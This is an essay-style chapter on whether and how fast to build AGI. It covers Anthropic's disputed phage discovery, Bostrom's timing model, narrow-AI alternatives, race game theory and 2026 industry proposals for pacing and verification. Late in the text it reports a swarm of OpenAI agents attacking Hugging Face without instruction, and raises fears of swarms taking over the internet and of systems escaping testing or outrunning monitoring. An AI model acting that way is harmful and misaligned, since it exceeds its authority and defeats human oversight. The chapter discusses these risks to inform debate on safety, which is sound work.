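Outside mathematics, the most prominent scientific claim of 2026 came from Anthropic. On 23 September the company announced that Claude had found an unusual system in bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei called it a "molecular machine" that might represent a new way to edit genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how the search worked:

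1. Biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to look through a huge database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.
2. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, then narrowed them down to the 20 most promising.
3. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR also involves repeated stretches of DNA.

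Anthropic says that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. If all the agents ran throughout, they used about 20,000 agent-hours, about what a person works in ten years. An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a scientist's work, but the total shows why builders like the approach, since few laboratories could assign 950 people to test a hunch for a day.

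Anthropic's scientists chose the general direction and ran the laboratory experiments. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude recognised the pattern beside it as part of an unknown system.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but they had regularly used Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company replied that it had not trained Claude on users'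 conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work, but outsiders currently cannot check what the model trained on.

If Anthropic is right, its agents independently found in a day something that specialists had considered worth years of study. That would be evidence that AI can speed up the search for promising leads, even though Mestre's group made the discovery first. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the result is much weaker evidence, because Claude might have been repeating what he had told it.

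Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic has not shown that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the research. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary. On the day of the announcement, Amodei told the United Nations that AI could bring "profound progress in the near future" on diseases that have afflicted humanity for millennia. The agents worked for 21 hours and saved weeks or months of analysis. That analysis comes at the start of developing a new treatment, which usually takes more than a decade.

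## The cost of delay, and whether narrower AI would do

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AGI led to cures on the scale that Dario Amodei predicts, each year without it would cost a great many lives. Some people conclude that building it quickly is a moral duty:

1. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 62 million people a year.
2. AGI would make it possible to prevent most of these deaths.
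3. Nothing else would prevent them as soon.
4. Therefore each year's delay costs tens of millions of lives.
5. Therefore people ought to build AGI as fast as they can.

Slow clinical trials weaken this argument less than they might seem to. If cures arrived ten years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year would still delay the cures by a year, and people they could have saved in that year would die. But the final step leaves out the chance that AGI itself kills people, which may be higher if builders hurry. The third premise also depends on narrower AI being unable to do the same work.

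### Present people and future people

Nick Bostrom's answer to this question has depended on whose lives he counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he considered the people who might live if humanity settled other stars. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, and supposed that each could support 10^10 people, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10^13 potential lives.

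Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this seems to make an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can hasten or delay technology by decades at most. By his reasoning, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years. Anyone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible should therefore choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

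He added that the answer changes if only people alive today count, which is roughly what philosophers call a person-affecting view. Those people gain nothing from stars that others settle after their deaths, so they must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) does this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He does not define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because his argument does not depend on the difference.

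### One year's delay

Take a world of 8.2 billion people, and suppose that a successful AGI would end nearly all deaths while a failed one would kill everybody. A year's delay costs about 62 million lives. If safety research during that year reduces the chance of failure by one percentage point, it saves 82 million lives on average. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.76 points:

| Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after a year's research | Lives the research saves, on average | Lives lost in the year |
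|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 164 million | 62 million |
| 20% | 19.8% | 16 million | 62 million |
| 5% | 2.5% | 205 million | 62 million |
| 5% | 4.5% | 41 million | 62 million |

Waiting saves lives in the first and third rows but not in the others. A high risk is therefore not enough to justify waiting, because waiting helps only if it makes the risk smaller. (The table slightly overstates the cost of delay, since the people who die during the year would have died anyway if AGI then failed.)

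If future people count fully, waiting is better in every row. By the 2003 estimate, a year's delay is justified if it reduces the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Even someone who values humanity's entire future only as much as the lives of everyone now alive would wait a year to reduce the risk by 0.38 percentage points.

### Bostrom's 2026 model

Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if their yearly chance of dying stayed at about 0.07%, as it is for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when

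(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while research reduces the risk. Waiting improves the odds of a successful launch, but some people die before it happens. In his model the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40.
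- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400.
- r is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the balance comes at a risk of 19%. A risk of 20% falls to that level in eight months. For other cases the best delays are:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
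|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Delays are longest when research makes slow but steady progress. Fast research is soon complete, and if research makes no progress, there is no reason to wait.

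These results depend heavily on the inputs. Economists often discount the future, giving benefits less weight the later they arrive. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 72%.

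Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. A yearly chance of dying of 1 in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he cites. His rate is too high because he gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, whereas the real chance is low for most people and climbs steeply in old age. With the actual rate of 0.76%, the break-even risk in the earlier example falls from 19% to 6%, and the best delay for a risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay would be a little shorter, since today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged.

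A more elaborate version separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can finally study the real system. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for the following year, cutting the risk nearly in half overall. The best pause then usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and it can even be worth reaching AGI sooner to start the pause sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on rates that he assumed and nobody has measured, and on the leading company pausing once it has built AGI.

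Clark (2026) introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". This heading is stronger than the paper's conclusion. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes.

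### Who agreed to the surgery?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. The comparison with surgery supports his objection, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch. Bostrom points out that an early launch is a better bet for people who are old, ill or poor than for people who are young and comfortable, so any single date makes some people take a risk for the benefit of others.

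Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most ordinary people would think it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. He allows for this with a formula from health economics that gives each extra year less value the more years a person has. Applied to whole lifespans, the formula makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. But a person with those preferences should still accept a 93% chance of death for a chance at 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would. The formula comes from studies of ordinary choices about health and may not describe how people feel about a gamble this large.

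The restriction to existing people is harder to defend. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader points out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's survival for a tiny chance of living forever. Replying to a different objection there, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this moral view is correct, and that it may be one part of a more complicated view. Another reader defends it by saying that most people show little concern for distant descendants in how they spend, vote and plan families. That may well be true, but even a little concern is enough to change the answer, given the break-even of 0.38 points.

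### Protection against pandemics and war

Another reason Bostrom gives to hurry is that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. He suggests it could counter new biological weapons, advise governments on the consequences of their decisions and help them avoid wars. This argument appeals even to people who care mainly about the distant future, because caution with AI would gain nothing if a pandemic destroyed civilisation in 2060.

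Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-time risk of launching AGI against the other dangers that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily AI risks of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. The result depends on how large the other dangers are. Suppose AGI would end them all, launching it now carries a 10% risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, humanity is most likely to survive by waiting over twenty years, until the AI risk is below 1%. If that chance is 1% a year, the best delay is little more than a year.

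Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and AI may change the true figure. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could help more people make biological weapons or lead to a major war. That would make a long pause at that stage more dangerous, but it is also a reason not to rush there. Governments can also reduce the risk of pandemics without AGI, for instance by testing sewage for new viruses, stockpiling masks and building vaccine factories in advance. These measures would not stop every attack, but they don't carry the risks of AGI.

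### Medicine without AGI

The figure of 62 million deaths a year is based on the assumption that AGI is the only source of medical progress. The death toll from delaying AGI should include only the deaths that AGI would prevent and other methods would not. If narrower AI and ordinary research could prevent half of the 62 million just as soon, a year's delay would lead to 31 million deaths.

Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make waiting less harmful. He calculates that if researchers slowed age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. He accepts that specialised AI might bring such a breakthrough, but doubts it would come quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials. Trials would also slow treatments that came from AGI.

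AlphaFold is the best example of what narrow AI can do for medicine. Google DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. The shape largely determines what a protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues to place the atoms. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with another scientist.

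AlphaFold, a narrow system that can't hold a conversation, has therefore sped up biology around the world. But protein folding suited narrow AI unusually well. Biologists had spent decades measuring well over 100,000 protein structures that a network could learn from, and they can check a prediction against a measurement. No comparable collection exists for the causes of ageing. Biologists using AlphaFold also still have to decide which protein to study, and whether a drug that blocks it would help a patient.

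### Broad ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited job, including some that help build new services. A hospital might use one to read scans, another to suggest drugs and another to check for side effects, while doctors choose what to do. Such a collection could eventually cover the whole range of mental work without any single system that pursues goals of its own. It would arguably be as capable as AGI, so Drexler's proposal challenges the need for a general *agent* more than the need for general ability. So far, though, companies have been moving toward selling agents that do long jobs by themselves, which saves customers the trouble of combining services.

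Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would also keep the AI's breadth and remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part invents theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. For example, a researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour. If the theories predict different results for an experiment, that experiment is worth running, so the system can help plan research without trying to bring about any particular result.

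Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. For example, a forecast that one candidate will win an election may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would have the system answer as though it did not exist, so that it cannot make its own predictions come true. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

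A Scientist AI could still help someone build an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again, and a short program could automate this loop. The design therefore protects better against accidents than against people who want an agent. It was still a research plan in 2025, so there was no evidence yet that it could perform as well as ordinary models. If it works, it might do well on many tests of general ability, but it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a highly autonomous system.

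Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks most of the danger comes from combining all three. He recommends building tools that lack at least one of them. AlphaFold is highly capable in its field but neither general nor autonomous, and a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. His scheme allows much useful AI, but it requires a limit on autonomy that companies would be tempted to relax a little with each new product.

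### The builders' reply

Builders answer that the hardest problems span several fields. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease may depend on genetics, chemistry, brain imaging, statistics and knowing how to run a trial. Someone has to notice that a result in one field solves a problem in another, and a collection of narrow tools can't do that. However, teams of human researchers already make such connections. The builders' argument is a good reason to expect general systems to be faster, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

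They can also point out that general systems have been overtaking specialised ones. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system made for mathematical proofs, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a geometry program. A year later, general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 also came from language models. This is what Richard Sutton's bitter lesson would predict, and it makes purely narrow tools look less competitive than they did in 2019.

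But specialised systems are still useful. The best way for a language model to find a protein's shape is to run AlphaFold or a similar program. The evidence in favour of breadth also doesn't show that AI should act autonomously. A general model that answers a scientist's questions has most of the advantages builders describe, and the scientist can still decide what to do with the answers.

### Critics of AGI as a goal

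The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that too many researchers and businesses try to imitate human abilities when they could extend them. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built robots to do every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most of the wealth created since then has come from new things rather than cheaper versions of old ones. He also worries that workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them rather than help them. The argument counts against copying people for its own sake. It is less effective against builders who want AGI to invent new things. Also, the same model can help one worker and replace another.

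In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the goal more completely. They regard AGI as a marketing idea without a clear meaning, and think both promises of paradise and warnings of extinction make companies' products seem more powerful than they are. They think this exaggeration distracts people from present harms such as surveillance, worse jobs and the use of writers' and artists' work without permission. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with their low opinion of what language models can do. But they also recommend asking exactly what a system automates, who benefits and how it was tested, and those questions are just as useful when the system works well.

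Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn of "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A team looking for a blood test that predicts how fast people age has to say what would count as success, while a team aiming for AGI can postpone the question for years. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals, choose them together with the people affected, and divide computing power more evenly among those goals. They concede that they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem, but point out that people often like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals.

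Builders can answer that language models became useful for thousands of purposes nobody had planned, and that separate projects might never have produced such a tool. That is a fair point, but companies have put far more money into general models than into narrow systems for medicine. Nobody knows how many of the 62 million deaths each year narrow systems could prevent with a similar budget.

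## The argument that others will build it anyway

People who think narrower AI would serve humanity better may still build AGI if they expect others to build it anyway. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Builders have drawn three arguments from the idea that others will build AGI anyway: that AGI is inevitable, that a careful company should be among those building it, and that democracies must build it before their rivals do. All three depend on the assumption that AGI is achievable in practice. The first makes AGI necessary in the sense that it is sure to happen. The other two imply only that, if AGI is coming, the right people need to lead its development.

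### Is AGI inevitable?

The boldest version comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Agents that can replace workers entirely will be far more useful than tools that only assist them.
2. Physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies people develop, and in what order.
3. Therefore somebody will build such agents, whatever any one person or company decides.
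4. Therefore the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

Simultaneous inventions are the best evidence for the second step. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, so the world would still have had telephones without Bell. Darwin and Wallace also arrived at natural selection separately.

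But the list leaves out things that people could have developed and didn't. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, collected examples in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. China imprisoned one of its scientists for editing the genes of human embryos that became babies, although a country that improved its citizens' genes might gain a large advantage. Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now.

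Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can answer that none of these technologies offered anything like its profits. Cloning a person earns very little, and gene-edited children take twenty years to grow up. The profits are a good reason to expect AGI to be harder to hold back, but they don't make restraint impossible. AGI may be easier to control than cloning in one respect, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres full of chips that few companies can make, while cloning needs only a small laboratory. That advantage may not last, because better software keeps reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

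The Cosmos Institute calls Mechanize's view "technocalvinism" and considers it closer to faith than to a law of history. The institute cites renewable energy as a case where people changed the direction of technology. Governments subsidised solar panels for decades while coal was cheaper, which economic incentives alone would not have led them to do.

The fourth step also assumes that people can hasten automation. This implies, perhaps unintentionally, that their choices affect when it arrives, even if it is inevitable, and a few years could matter a great deal for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but he still called for slowing it down in September.

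Inevitability also doesn't settle who is to blame. Everyone dies eventually, but a doctor who hastens a patient's death can't excuse it by saying it was bound to happen. The Cosmos Institute reads the essay as an excuse of this kind. The essay's writers also have a commercial interest in its argument, since they founded Mechanize, a startup that makes simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* quotes the company's founding announcement, which gives its aim as the full automation of the economy.

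### The careful builder

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 on a similar theory. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some safety problems appear only in the most advanced models, so safety researchers need to work with those models.

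In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully people train, test and release their systems. A company that does this well can publish its methods, attract good staff and put pressure on others to match it, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but worries that applicants may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

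Whether a careful newcomer reduces the total risk depends on how the others react. Suppose a careless company would build AGI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a newcomer whose AGI would carry a 10% chance joins, and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk is 22.5%, higher than the 20% without the newcomer. The newcomer increases the overall risk if hurrying raises each company's risk by more than a third. The newcomer's example could also make the careless company safer. If that company's risk fell to 12%, with no extra hurry, the overall risk would be 11%.

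Nobody has measured these effects, but past events give reason to worry that competition makes companies rush. Altman wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. When ChatGPT and Microsoft's new search engine threatened Google's business, Google rushed out a competitor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, is now OpenAI's closest rival. According to *Core Views*, Anthropic had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the field. By late 2026 its models were at or near the top of public rankings.

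Amodei admits that there is "a real tension", since a company has more influence when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence draws others in, and that its safety standards are still badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind. The careful-builder argument therefore supports staying close to the frontier more than advancing it.

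Anthropic can reply that the race would have happened anyway. In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, and several rich companies could have scaled it up. This may be true, but it would be hard to show that they would have done it as fast.

### Democracies and their rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies must not let China build it first. He also argued that a lead of two years, rather than two months, would help with safety because it would give the leading country time to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

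Amodei makes a more cautious version of the argument. He thinks democracies that refused to build powerful AI would leave it to authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models. He also wants to restrict unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one without permission.

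These measures slow the rival instead of speeding up one's own side, so they are easier to combine with caution. Going faster may not increase the lead. Aschenbrenner complained that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their most important secrets. If he was right, China could soon copy an American breakthrough.

The argument also depends on what the rival is doing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but the project went on. China's government may well want AGI as much as Aschenbrenner thinks, but Grace warns against treating this as certain or assuming that Chinese researchers and officials could never share the fear of a catastrophe.

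Even if China is racing, that is mainly a reason for one side not to pause alone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei also rejects a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes people can build it safely, and those reasons would apply to a worldwide pause too. Winning the race also doesn't help if the winner can't control what it has built.

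A democratic winner might abuse its power, too. OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* that it would rather see power spread widely than concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. A plan for any one country to gain a decisive advantage over all the others is hard to reconcile with that preference.

### A race between two builders

A small model shows why builders who fear a race may still join one. Two builders, A and B, each choose whether to race or take care. If only one races, it finishes first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, because the loser still gets some of the benefits, so an even chance is worth 60 on average. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, whoever causes it. Its probability is 5% if both take care and 20% if either races. Each cell gives A's average result, then B's:

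| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 57, 57 | 16, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 16 | 48, 48 |

If B takes care, A gets 80 by racing and 57 by taking care. If B races, A gets 48 by racing and 16 by taking care. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 48, although each would get 57 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

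Greater danger changes the game. Suppose racing brings a 50% chance of catastrophe:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 57, 57 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Now A does better to take care if B does, since 57 is more than 50. But if B races, A still does better to race. A should take care only if it is at least 74% sure that B will. The game changes from one kind to the other when the risk from racing passes 43%.

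For fear to prevent a race, however, both sides have to share it. If B believes the first table, B will race whatever A does. A will expect this and race too, even if A believes the second table. In that case, persuading B of the danger would help more than frightening A further.

Grace describes a more extreme case, which she calls a suicide race, in which everyone dies whoever wins, so nobody gains by joining. In the second table, A would do better to hold back even if B raced, as long as both of them racing would raise the risk above 83%.

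Verification can make cheating less attractive. In the first table, both builders could promise to take care and let inspectors in. If the inspectors catch A cheating early enough, B starts racing too, and A gets 48 instead of 80. A still gains by cheating unless the inspectors have more than a 72% chance of catching A in time. A penalty of 40 for getting caught would lower that threshold to 32%. In the second table, neither builder wants to cheat on a careful partner, so inspectors only need to reassure each builder that the other is being careful.

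Without such checks, a country may sign a treaty and then break it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its own programme.

The model also explains why Aschenbrenner wants a long lead. A builder far enough ahead can take care and still finish first, which is worth 95 rather than 80. But cooperation is harder for a leader who believes a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. If second place is worth 0 instead of 20, taking care is the best response to a careful rival only when the risk from racing exceeds about 53%, up from 43%.

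These numbers are invented, and real builders make this choice repeatedly. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because a builder that cheats can expect the other side to retaliate. It helps less if one breakthrough, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, could decide the race before anyone can respond.

### Money

Part of the value of coming first is commercial. In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion. The company had committed $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over eight years, about 70 times that revenue, so it had to sell far more AI or find much more investment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share offering, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion in one round. Amodei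 described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the commercial case for moving fast in a September 2025 podcast, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He was talking about the risk to his company, which is not the same as the risk to the public. If Meta builds superintelligence a few years late, its shareholders may lose a lot of money, but its customers can buy from someone else.

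"Someone else would do it anyway" is a very convenient belief for people who would become rich by doing it, so it deserves more scrutiny than they are likely to give it. Their financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, though. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission, and Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company.

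Self-interest can also favour restraint. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan a joint body to set safety standards, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Meta competes with those laboratories and Nvidia sells the chips, so both have interests of their own, but large companies often benefit from rules that small ones can't afford to follow.

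### From racing to pacing

Builders proposed limits well before they felt much pressure to adopt them. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading companies could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. It also suggested that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, could check the most powerful systems. OpenAI doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence altogether without something like worldwide surveillance.

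The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern neural networks, signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

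By the following summer, people inside the companies were also calling for restraint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts a July letter from 1,134 employees, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. In September Amodei (2026), the head of a leading company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

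He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
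2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

In the model's terms, the evaluators supply the verification, and the later steps bring in more of the players. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported Amodei, but he doubted that research would slow down and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of released products, but it would not help with systems that escape during testing or stop the race inside the companies.

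President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America dominant. There were some grounds for this suspicion, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it advanced chips. But neither government refused all cooperation. The White House later announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Six technology companies also joined a White House accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

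In mid-October Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Infobae and The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* give the details:

- **An international inspectorate.** A body like the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computation. Altman reportedly favours this.
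- **A merger.** The leading laboratories would combine in one organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- **A single winner.** One company would build AI that improves itself, then use its power to cut rivals off from chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this outcome terrible.

If the merger gave the two builders in the first table equal shares of the benefits, each would get 60 from success no matter who finished first. Racing would then yield 48 and mutual care 57, so neither would have any reason to race. The drawback is that one organisation would hold all the power that competition now divides.

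Altman reportedly also told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want an agreement and still race until there is one. But when competitors see OpenAI racing, they have the same reason to keep racing.

The proposals became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on AI's role in building its successors. Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as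 safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one.

Altman and Brockman argue that people might lose control of even a system that shared human goals if they could no longer understand it. They want the first limit to depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. They favour measuring capability with Pachocki's perplexity scores, alongside other tests.

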